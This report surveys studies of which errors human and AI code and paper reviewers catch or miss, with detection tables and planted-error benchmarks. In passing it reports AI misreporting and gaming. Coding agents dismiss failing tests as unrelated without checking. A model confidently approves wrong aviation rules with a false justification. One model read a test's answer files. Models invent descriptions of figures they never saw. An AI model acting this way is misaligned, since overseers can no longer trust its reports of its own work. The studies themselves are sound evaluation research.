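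| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Share caught in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Poor input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

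Paul and colleagues explain the differences by how much of the program a reviewer has to understand. The C function `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available, and anyone who knows it is dangerous can object on seeing its name. To judge access control, a reviewer has to know who should be allowed to do what, and which other parts of the program enforce it. The two kinds of resource error differ in the same way. A reviewer can often see within a few lines that a program never releases a block of memory, but may have to follow the memory through several files to discover that the program uses it after releasing it.

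Input validation means checking that data from outside the program is safe to use. Paul and colleagues put input validation errors among the defects that reviewers may need to run the code to find. But an ordinary run won't reveal them, because the program works properly until someone enters a value the programmer didn't expect.

#### What the percentages mean

The percentages in the table are shares of the defects that Paul and colleagues collected, not detection rates. They collected the caught and missed defects separately, so the overall balance between the two depends on how many of each they found. Suppose they found half of the race conditions and input-validation defects that reviewers caught, but only a tenth of those that reviewers missed. The true totals would be 146 race conditions caught and 100 missed, a detection rate of 59% rather than the table's 88%. For input validation,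 the totals would be 18 caught and 720 missed, a rate of 2% rather than 11%.

A comparison between types would survive this problem. The odds that a race condition was caught are 73 to 10 in the sample, and for input validation they are 9 to 72:

(73/10) / (9/72) ≈ 58

With the hypothetical totals, (146/100) / (18/720) is also about 58. But this works only if the researchers were equally likely to find every type of defect, and they probably weren't. To find the defects that reviewers caught, they searched review comments for 105 keywords, including "race", "overflow", "leak" and "strcpy". The search would find a comment like "this could race" but not "what if this number is negative?" If reviewers describe some types of defect in plainer words than others, missing such comments would affect the results, although Paul and colleagues thought it would not. The search may well have missed many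 input-validation problems that reviewers caught.

#### Race conditions

A race condition occurs when a program's result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. To find one, a reviewer has to imagine the operations overlapping in different orders. The Chromium OS reviewers caught 73 of the 83 race conditions in the sample, although one developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) called them "borderline impossible to catch on the fly".

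The keyword search probably inflated that figure, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers miss any error that takes difficult reasoning to find. Paul and colleagues infer that these developers have the expertise to secure programs that do several things at once. Operating system developers may look for race conditions out of habit, much as trained journal reviewers look for faulty randomisation.

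Reviewers who were familiar with the particular file were more likely to catch a security defect. Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to catch one, perhaps because they were tired or rushed, or because finding security defects is a separate skill. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Changes spread across many directories were more likely to get through with a defect.

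Experts from outside a team may catch some of what colleagues miss. In *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a technology company that brings in experts from other divisions to inspect code after it has passed peer review and testing. These inspectors found more complicated and deep-rooted defects than the peer reviewers had. They may not have been better reviewers, though, because the peer reviewers had already removed many of the easier defects.

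#### AI reviewers and context

AI reviewers also do worse when a bug depends on code outside the change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had found before or after the change was accepted. The odds that an AI reviewer caught a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the changed lines. On a company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible this way, performance fell by as much as 25.5%.

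The best model in the benchmark, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the missed bugs were somewhat harder for the model too. The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and the researchers scored only whether one of those comments described the known bug.

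### Reviewers and input validation

A controlled experiment avoids the Chromium OS study's sampling problem because every reviewer gets code with a known defect. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Each participant received one of two versions, neither of which checked its input properly.

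In one version, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command. Someone could attack the database by typing part of a command instead of an ID, which is called SQL injection. The other version accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. In a vacation system, for instance, subtracting minus five days from a balance adds five days.

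Both defects have the same cause and the same kind of fix, and reviewers could recognise either from the code in front of them. But SQL injection is a textbook attack that looks familiar, whereas reviewers had to work out for themselves what a negative number would do.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them look again.

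| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Found it in either review | 65 (81%) | 21 (32%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Input validation defects were among the types most often missed in the Chromium OS sample, yet nearly two-thirds of these reviewers caught SQL injection before any warning. A broad category such as "input validation" can therefore include some defects that most reviewers recognise on sight and others that most miss.

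The warning helps distinguish errors that reviewers miss because they aren't looking for them from errors that they don't recognise. Some participants said they had been looking at the general quality of the code and needed a reminder to think about security. Once reminded, almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it after the reminder, so most of the 52 probably didn't recognise the danger even when looking for one. Eight participants said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Reviewers who find one fault may stop looking before they find a worse one.

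The two groups found that ordinary bug, an unusual case that the code handled wrongly, at similar rates (49% and 56%). The difference on the vulnerabilities is therefore unlikely to come from one group being more careful. The experiment had no version without a vulnerability, so it can't show whether the warning also led people to object to sound code.

### People checking an AI agent's code

A more recent experiment had a design close to Willison's distinction between errors that running the code exposes and errors that it doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the code passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect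 that violated a less obvious requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case.

Participants could read the requirements, inspect the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers also told them that the checks covered only basic functions. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

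The experiment doesn't provide a comparable detection rate for visible failures, because participants had to get a passing result before they could submit their work, and the comment told them what was wrong. Visible failures help in the same way in ordinary programming, since a developer can hardly deliver a program that won't run.

Several things predicted who would catch a silent defect:

- Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.
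- People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Fixing the defect may account for some of the extra time.
- The defect itself mattered most of all. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another.

Participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the requirements or thinking about unusual cases, so good checking may look like inactivity. A manager who judged oversight by counting clicks and messages could easily reward the less careful reviewer.

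Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. Practice could explain part of this improvement, and their confidence remained about as high as before. Seeing the agent fail had a briefer effect, if any. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, and task order varied between the groups. None of these defects came from a model trained to persuade reviewers that wrong code is right, and such training could make defects harder to notice.

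Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may make them look at it for longer but not more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers reviewing Python code that humans had written. The engineers looked at passages for longer when a label attributed them to an AI tool, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, the researchers' measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the engineers found.

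#### When agents check their own work

Developers increasingly leave checking to the agent that wrote the code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents rarely express uncertainty and that errors are usually discovered only when users inspect the work. Willison expected agents that run their own code to notice and correct invented functions. Such agents seem much less dependable with other errors.

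*FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software that they had to extend in stages. When an agent made an error in one stage, it failed to notice the error during the next stage in 94.9% of cases. Agents noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them.

Even a failed test did not always lead to a repair. Of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, agents dismissed the failure in 321 as unrelated to their work or already present before it. They checked this in only 23 of those cases, by running the same test on the code they started with. Some of the unchecked explanations may have been true.

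### AI reviewers and specialist rules

AI reviewers are trained on a great deal of code, so they should be good at spotting familiar bugs. They may do worse when code is wrong only because it breaks a rule in aviation, finance or medicine. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in three small experiments. Each used five short functions with one planted bug per function, and each AI reviewer examined every function five times without being told what it was supposed to do.

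The first test used textbook programming errors, such as an incorrect rule for leap years. Claude caught all five in every run.

The second test used code that broke a specialist convention. At first, the comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could find each bug by comparing the code with the comment. Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral ones to fix this, and Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth, which involved estimating an interest rate between two known ones.

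The function used linear interpolation, which moves in a straight line from one rate to the next. Zietsman's convention called for log-linear interpolation, which does the same with the logarithms of the rates. If w is how far the wanted date lies between the two known dates, as a fraction from 0 to 1, the two methods give

linear: r = (1 − w)r₁ + w r₂

log-linear: ln r = (1 − w) ln r₁ + w ln r₂

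Halfway between 3% and 5%, the linear method gives 4%, while the log-linear method gives √(3% × 5%), or about 3.87%. The difference could be worth a lot of money on a large loan, but both the 4% figure and the code that produces it look reasonable. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the function correct.

This is an example of a misapplied principle. Claude may have known both methods, but nothing in the code showed which one the user needed. A human reviewer without that information would also have had to guess.

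#### Four reviewers compared

The third test used five new functions and four AI reviewers. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer caught the bug.

| What the function does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assigns a time to the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
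| Checks the order of a patient's diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

International rules require jets to carry enough reserve fuel for 30 minutes and piston aircraft enough for 45. The code swapped the two figures. In all five runs, Claude missed the error and stated that the swapped figures were the correct rules. Zietsman suggests the error is plausible because a larger aircraft might seem to need a larger reserve. A reviewer who asked Claude to explain its approval would have received a confident but false justification.

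The function allowed a diagnosis code for the external cause of an injury to be the patient's principal diagnosis. The coding guidelines prohibit this, but no reviewer caught the error.

Repeating the review with the same model would have helped very little, because in 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and function, the reviewer caught the bug either every time or never. Park and colleagues saw much the same when they repeatedly asked one model about omissions. Adding a different model helped more, since Gemini caught the fuel error that the other three missed. But all four missed the bug in the diagnosis codes, and a majority vote would have rejected Gemini's finding on the fuel error.

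Small clues in the code also affected the results. An early version of the gas-day function included an unused line that loaded a tool for calculating time differences. Amazon Q caught the bug five times out of five when that line was present and twice when it was not. Gemini had to repeat the whole test because it had found and read the files containing the answers.

These tests cover 15 bugs that a single author chose and planted, partly to support an argument against relying on AI review. They can't show how often AI reviewers miss such errors in real software. Every function contained a bug, so the tests can't measure the false-alarm rate either. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may apply more of these rules. But the tests do show that a reviewer can catch every textbook bug and still miss the same specialist error every time.

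### Executable specifications

Zietsman's remedy is to write down what the program should do in a form that a computer can test. This executable specification consists of scenarios, each giving a starting situation, an action and the required result. In one scenario, a list of ten items is shown five to a page, with pages numbered from zero, and a request for page 1 must return items 6 to 10. Software runs the program on each scenario and reports any result that differs from the required one.

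The specifications caught all 15 of Zietsman's bugs, as expected, since whoever wrote each scenario knew which bug it had to catch. More usefully, with a scenario in place, reviewers don't need to know the aviation rule or notice that the program breaks it. "Given a jet, the required reserve is 30 minutes" turns the swapped fuel rules into a failed test, which is as easy to see as a call to an invented function.

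Whoever writes the scenario still has to know the rule. The difficult work moves from reviewing the code to writing the specification, which an expert can do once instead of at every review. Checking is also faster, since running a scenario takes seconds.

A written rule can help even if it isn't executable. In the flawed first version of Zietsman's second test, comments stating the conventions gave Claude enough to check the code against. But written rules leave more room for error than executable ones. Zietsman cites research by Jin and Chen in which language models often judged that correct code violated its written requirements, particularly when asked to explain their reasoning.

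The first of two main weaknesses of specifications is that they cover only the cases someone thought to include. All the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks, which were in effect a partial executable specification. Participants knew the checks were incomplete, yet they let most of the defects through.

The other weakness is that the specification may be wrong. A good scenario for the program that calculates the chance of disease would give the three figures from the medical note and require an answer of about 9.2%. A program that returned the sensitivity, 90%, would fail. But a physician who made the same mistake as the program would write 90% as the required answer, and the test would pass the faulty program and reject a correct one.

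## Automated checkers and what each can detect

A program can be checked against a specification, a set of answers written in advance. Most AI output comes without such answers, so automated checkers compare it with something else. What a checker compares the output with limits the errors it can find, however good the software is. The medical note described earlier, which wrongly gave a patient a 90% chance of disease, is a convenient test case.

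| Checker | What it compares the text with | What it could catch in the note | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The cited source | An invented trial, or a real one cited for the wrong figure | Three correct figures and a wrong conclusion |
| Semantic entropy | The model's other answers to the same question | A trial whose details change each time | A mistake the model makes every time |
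| Code or computer algebra | A fresh calculation | A slip in the arithmetic | The wrong formula, if the code uses it too |
| Model judge | The rest of the text and what the judge learned in training | A contradiction, and perhaps the misused sensitivity | A fault the judge considers normal practice |
| Proof checker | Formal definitions and rules of logic | The step from sensitivity to chance of disease | A formal statement that doesn't mean what the doctor asked |

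### Looking up the source

A retrieval checker identifies a claim with a citation, retrieves the cited document and asks a model whether the document supports the claim. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) built such a checker into Skepthical, their system for reviewing scientific papers.

A model first selects the paper's most important cited claims, one for every 10,000 characters up to a maximum of ten. The software matches each claim to an entry in the reference list and downloads the cited paper from arXiv, a public archive of preprints. Another model reads the cited paper and rates the claim as supported, weakly supported, partially supported, contradicted or unrelated. It is instructed to use only the attached paper, since information about the work from its training may be wrong. A second round checks up to three more claims that look suspicious.

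The process can fail at any stage. The software may not select the faulty claim, the archive may not have the cited paper, or the model may misread it. Even a perfect comparison shows only that the source supports the sentence. If the medical note cites good sources for the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, all three claims pass, but the checker doesn't test how the note combined them.

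### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Some checkers need no source at all. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, relied on the fact that a model that makes something up will often make up something different next time. Their method asks the model the same question several times. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

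H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a doctor asks a model ten times how many patients a trial enrolled and gets five different numbers, twice each. The entropy is ln 5, or about 1.6, which is a strong warning. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.

A model that confuses sensitivity with the chance of disease may well answer "90%" all ten times, and the entropy will be 0 then too. Farquhar and colleagues said they aimed the method at answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, not at errors a model makes consistently.

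Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats from one attempt to the next, whether they are fabrications or reasoning errors. Some fabrications are repeated this way, including many of the package names that models invented in Spracklen and colleagues' experiment. A model's reasoning can also vary between attempts, and the method may then catch the faulty reasoning.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) later reduced the computation this method needs. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, they trained simple classifiers to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity while it produces a single answer. Because the classifiers estimate the same quantity, a confident and consistent mistake should still get a low score.

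### Running the numbers

Software can redo a calculation exactly, once somebody has told it what to calculate. In Skepthical, two models separately list the numerical statements in a paper, and the system keeps those they agree on. Another model rereads each passage to confirm the number. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic for eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table's rows add up or a ratio matches the figures behind it. One of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted was a claim that a method ran about 200 times faster, cutting the time from 13 hours to 6 minutes, when a 200-fold speedup would cut it to 3.9 minutes.

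The system checks formulas with computer algebra, software that manipulates equations symbolically. It tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, tries random values for the unknowns, and checks that the units match. These checks can catch an error partway through a derivation, but not a wrong starting equation followed by correct steps. So a model also compares the starting equations with the standard versions it has learned.

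The weak point is the translation from prose to code. If the model that writes the program repeats the error in the medical note, the program will do the arithmetic correctly and confirm the wrong answer, as with a mistaken specification.

### Asking another model

A model acting as judge checks a text for faults using only the text itself and what it learned in training. It is the only one of these checkers that can look for any kind of error, but it is also the hardest to characterise, because what it catches depends so much on the model and the question.

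In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. In 7.8% of the 1,858 pairs, the experiment relied on a theorem or guarantee whose conditions the altered design no longer met, which is close to misapplying a principle.

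The models had to choose the sounder of two designs, and they got credit only if they chose it when the designs were shown in both orders. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts who examined a sample estimated that about 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw, so some of the choices marked wrong were probably defensible. The researchers had also removed many of the easiest pairs.

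When the models went wrong, they often noticed the altered feature and then excused it. One model observed that a design leaked information it shouldn't have, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. In other cases, models accepted a flaw because it was common practice in the field, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. This is the last of the three ways an error can get past a reviewer, in which the reviewer notices it but lets it through.

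On a harder subset of the pairs, the models were more accurate when the prompt stated that one design was flawed, and most accurate when it also named the type of flaw. Park and colleagues also got better results when they gave a model definitions of the errors to look for.

A supervisor usually has only one design to judge, with no sound version beside it. When models scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the usual normal-curve assumptions, this can be converted to d′:

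d′ = √2 × z(0.688) ≈ 0.7

A d′ of 0.7 is slightly lower than that of the strict reviewer in the earlier example. It is probably still an overestimate, because it comes from comparing two versions of the same experiment. Someone who rejected every proposal below a fixed score would also have to deal with differences between topics.

### Checking a proof in Lean

A proof checker such as Lean checks an argument that a person or a model has rewritten in a formal language. It accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. To use a theorem, the author has to supply a proof that its conditions hold.

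A formal proof checker catches the errors that human readers of proofs missed in the experiments described earlier. It would reject the argument about √n at its unstated rule about increasing sequences, because the rule is false and has no proof. In the argument about the integral of 1/x, it would reject the unjustified swap of a limit and an integral. It would also catch omissions, because a missing step leaves the proof incomplete.

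Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its user intended. Suppose that whoever translates the medical note defines "chance of disease" as the share of ill people who test positive. Lean will accept a proof that it equals 90%, because under that definition it does. A less obvious mistranslation can occur when a formula relies on the everyday meaning of division or subtraction. Lean's main mathematical library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

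The proof assistant Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, which helps reviewers spot an invented one. But the list leaves out assumptions written into the theorem itself, so a reviewer has to read the statement. Lean therefore rejects invalid steps but can accept an invented premise or a misdescribed goal, which is the reverse of the pattern this report describes. Reviewers still have less to check, since a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. However, few medical notes or legal memos are written in a form that Lean can check.

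### Planting 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the most detailed comparison of AI reviewers by type of error. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the tested models' training data. For each paper, they made one copy with no planted errors and three copies with four planted errors each, one of each type. The errors had three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant.

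| Type of error | A subtle example | A blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Another paper's result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | An upper limit in the cited work becomes a lower limit |
| Numerical | A ratio is 0.34 in the body and 0.35 in the abstract | Two parts of a whole are 40% and 75% |
| Mathematical | A plus sign becomes a minus in a minor term | γ² = 1/√(1 − v²) replaces 1/(1 − v²) |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract contradicts the results |

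Twelve systems reviewed the papers, counting each combination of model or agent and prompt as one system. Three models were each given a one-sentence request for a referee report and, separately, detailed instructions of almost 6,000 words. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, was given the same two prompts. The other four systems were Skepthical and three publicly available reviewers. A panel of three models judged whether each review had found each planted error. One of the researchers judged the reviews of a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 127 of the 132.

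The table gives detection rates for the systems with detailed instructions and for Skepthical. In each cell, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.

| System | Citation | Numerical | Mathematical | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% / 57.8% | 79.5% / 91.1% | 75.6% / 91.1% | 72.7% / 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% / 57.8% | 79.1% / 84.4% | 55.0% / 77.8% | 58.1% / 68.9% |
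| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% / 26.7% | 57.8% / 57.8% | 45.2% / 62.2% | 35.6% / 57.8% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% / 60.0% | 91.1% / 86.7% | 71.4% / 71.1% | 55.6% / 75.6% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% / 53.3% | 80.0% / 91.1% | 73.8% / 77.8% | 82.2% / 84.4% |

Each rate is based on about 45 errors, so most have a margin of error of 10 to 15 points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap between 18.2% and 75.6%.

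The numerical results are striking compared with those of Cole and colleagues' human readers, many of whom never did the arithmetic. The rates aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different, but automated checkers can do the tedious checks for numerical inconsistencies that people skip.

Combining two checkers could help further. Skepthical and Claude Code each missed some numerical errors on the astrophysics papers, but their hits and misses were almost unrelated. If they were fully independent, the pair would catch

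1 − (0.20 × 0.089) ≈ 98%

#### What the citation errors show

AI reviewers missed errors about sources most often, while errors in mathematics, which take more skill to find, were among those they caught most. These results do not contradict the claim in this report's title, because the citation errors misrepresented real sources rather than inventing them. The software that planted the errors could not add, remove or change a reference, so every citation still led to a real paper and a search for its title would not have revealed the error.

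Only one planted error resembles a fabrication, a remark that unreported "preliminary checks" had shown an effect. Zubeldia and colleagues group such remarks with broken cross-references and inconsistent methods in a "general" category, so their results can't show how often reviewers caught them.

Many of the mathematical errors weren't faulty inferences either. A flipped sign is closer to a copying mistake, and a model trained on many examples of the correct formula can detect the difference without following the argument. A citation error and a mathematical error both rated "subtle" may also differ greatly in how hard they are to catch, and a different choice of errors could have widened or narrowed the gap. The results do refute the broader assumption that errors of fact are always easier to catch than errors in technical reasoning.

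The location of the evidence best explains the gap. A reviewer could often find a mathematical error using only the page and general knowledge, but it usually needed the cited paper to know that a result was 14.3% rather than 16.5%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited paper but never did. Skepthical retrieved papers as a fixed part of its process, and it had the highest citation rate on astrophysics.

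Retrieval accounts for only about half of the 46.7% detection rate. Skepthical's reviews identified 21 of the 45 citation errors, but the sections written by the retrieval module identified only 11. The other ten, or 22% of the total, came from models reading the paper as a whole, which is close to the rate for models without retrieval. When the module missed an error, it was usually because it hadn't selected the faulty claim to check. Human reviewers who look up only some references have the same problem, so checking every claim should help more than comparing the selected few more carefully.

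Computer algebra contributed even less. The mathematics module identified 7 of the 31 mathematical errors in Skepthical's reviews, and GPT-5.5 did about as well without algebra software.

On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's detection rate for citation errors rose to 57.8%, while Skepthical's barely changed. This was partly because the errors were easier to spot, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. A reader who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 errors without opening the source, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that the easier errors account for about a quarter of the improvement among models without retrieval, and they attribute the rest to the models' greater familiarity with machine-learning research. Memory can evidently replace an external reference in a well-known field, but that is little help to a lawyer or doctor with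 an obscure question.

#### False flags and who has to judge them

On the copies without planted errors, 30% of the mathematical flags that the stronger systems raised on astrophysics papers were clearly false, as were 67% of those on machine-learning papers. For general issues, the figure was 3%. These rates are shares of all flags, not of sound passages, so they can't be converted to d′. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, which could favour Skepthical over its rivals.

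Some flags are harder to check than others. An editor can settle a flag about a contradiction between the abstract and the results by reading two passages. To dismiss a false mathematical flag, a reader has to work through the mathematics, which takes much the same skill as finding a real error. If a machine-learning paper gets nine mathematical flags, about six will be false. An author who has wasted an afternoon on those may reasonably start to ignore the rest, and the checker's high detection rate will then do little good.

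Catching more errors can also mean raising more false flags. With a shorter, 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error to look for and gave brief examples, GPT-5.5 caught 90.5% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, up from 75.6%. But 17.1% of all its flags were false, up from 3.4%. Its overall detection rate with this prompt was 68.9%, within two points of Skepthical's, though Skepthical is much more complex.

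### Flaws in research logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found something very different in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They planted errors in the links between a paper's results, its conclusions and its main finding. One edit changed "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech methods" into a claim to outperform all existing models. Others presented a correlation as a cause, dropped the conditions on a finding, or weakened a result while leaving the conclusion that depended on it unchanged.

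The test used 391 flawed versions of 133 papers on AI and language processing. For comparison, the researchers made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as British spelling in place of American. They then measured whether automated reviewers gave the flawed versions more comments about soundness, fewer positive remarks or lower scores than the harmless ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any reviewer they tested.

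The reviewers may still have noticed some flaws. Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in the review as a whole, not whether it named the planted error. Reviews also varied a great deal after harmless edits, which could hide an occasional detection. The researchers did confirm that their measures responded to an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. The test could therefore recognise a reliable reviewer, but it may not have been able to distinguish a reviewer that occasionally caught flaws from one that never did.

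*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) later tested flaw detection directly on 115 papers from the same data, each with one planted flaw. A flaw counted as detected if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Fang et al.'s own system caught 27% of the flaws, and the next best caught 21%.

ProReviewer keeps a log of the paper's claims, each marked as supported, weak, invalid or still to verify, and uses it to decide which section to read next. This helped most with overstated findings. ProReviewer caught 24% of them, while the three systems that ran on a much larger model caught 9% or 10%. Its rates for altered results (29%) and conclusions (27%) were closer to the best rates among the other systems. Fang and colleagues traced many of its misses to overlooked numbers and confusion about the direction of causation. ProReviewer recorded other errors in its log but left them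 out of the final review.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports results for narrower types of error, using 145 planted errors and two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Under an ordinary reviewing prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors overall. Pixtral caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", while Qwen caught less than 30%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

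Both are contradictions, but a reader who knows the convention that a result with p above 0.05 isn't significant can see the first in one sentence. Seeing the second requires comparing the sentence with a table elsewhere. Cole and colleagues' human readers had much the same difficulty. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised the overall detection rate to 22.2%. Alharbi had removed the reference lists to hide the authors' identities, so the audit couldn't test citation errors. It did find that half of the reviews based on text alone contained fabricated descriptions of figures that the models had never received.

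### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.5 caught most of the mathematical errors in one benchmark, while the best system in another caught 27% of the flaws in research logic. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to this gap.

The most obvious difference is between models. With the same one-sentence prompt and the same astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing, OpenReviewer-8B and the detector from PaperAudit-Bench, caught less than 3%. The PaperAudit-Bench detector found none of the citation errors in either field. Dycke and Gurevych mainly tested models of the GPT-4 generation and smaller open ones, and Fang and colleagues tested open models on their data, so stronger models might do considerably better on that data.

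*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Its best system, which ran on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. The system reads a paper one passage at a time and compares each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. This method caught 68.4% of the reasoning errors, compared with 36.8% for a single request to review the whole paper. It improved detection of small changes to formulas by less. This pattern is consistent with models missing many reasoning errors because the conflicting statements are pages apart, and it suggests that much of the weakness comes from how people use the models.

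Prompts matter for similar reasons. The detailed instructions raised Gemini's overall detection rate on astrophysics papers from 11.9% to 37.3%, but raised GPT-5.5's by less than one percentage point. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations when given the detailed instructions, but none when given the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools both times.

The errors also differ in what a model needs to recognise them. Dycke and Gurevych argue that earlier studies reported higher detection rates because many of the errors they used, such as a mistake in a standard formula, could be caught from memory. The wrong formula for γ² in the astrophysics benchmark is one example. An overstated finding has no correct version for the model to remember. "Outperforms all existing models" is a normal phrase in a machine-learning paper, and it is wrong only because of what that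 paper's experiments covered.

The scoring rules differ too. A system that lists every possible fault will match more planted errors than one that writes a short list of weaknesses. In a benchmark of ten psychology papers (Litvak, 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 planted errors, the most of any system. It also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues let the public use their system, users complained most often about false positives and nitpicks.

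The models Litvak tested caught nearly all of the first set of planted errors, so Litvak made the task harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Together, the eleven configurations then caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, and running the same model again did not help, much as Park and colleagues found with repeated calls.

One of the seven was a missing statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. Retrieval and recalculation couldn't detect the omission because there was no false sentence to look up or sum to redo. A checker could find it easily if its instructions listed the statements that every psychology paper should contain.

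## Records of errors that passed review in real use

Published papers and court filings show that large numbers of fabrications get through ordinary review, even though anyone could expose most of them with a search.

### Invented references in scientific papers

The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections. It estimated that the collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

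Software first searched for each title in an index built from two research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were unlikely to be academic works, and the researchers repaired badly extracted titles. They searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that still had no match.

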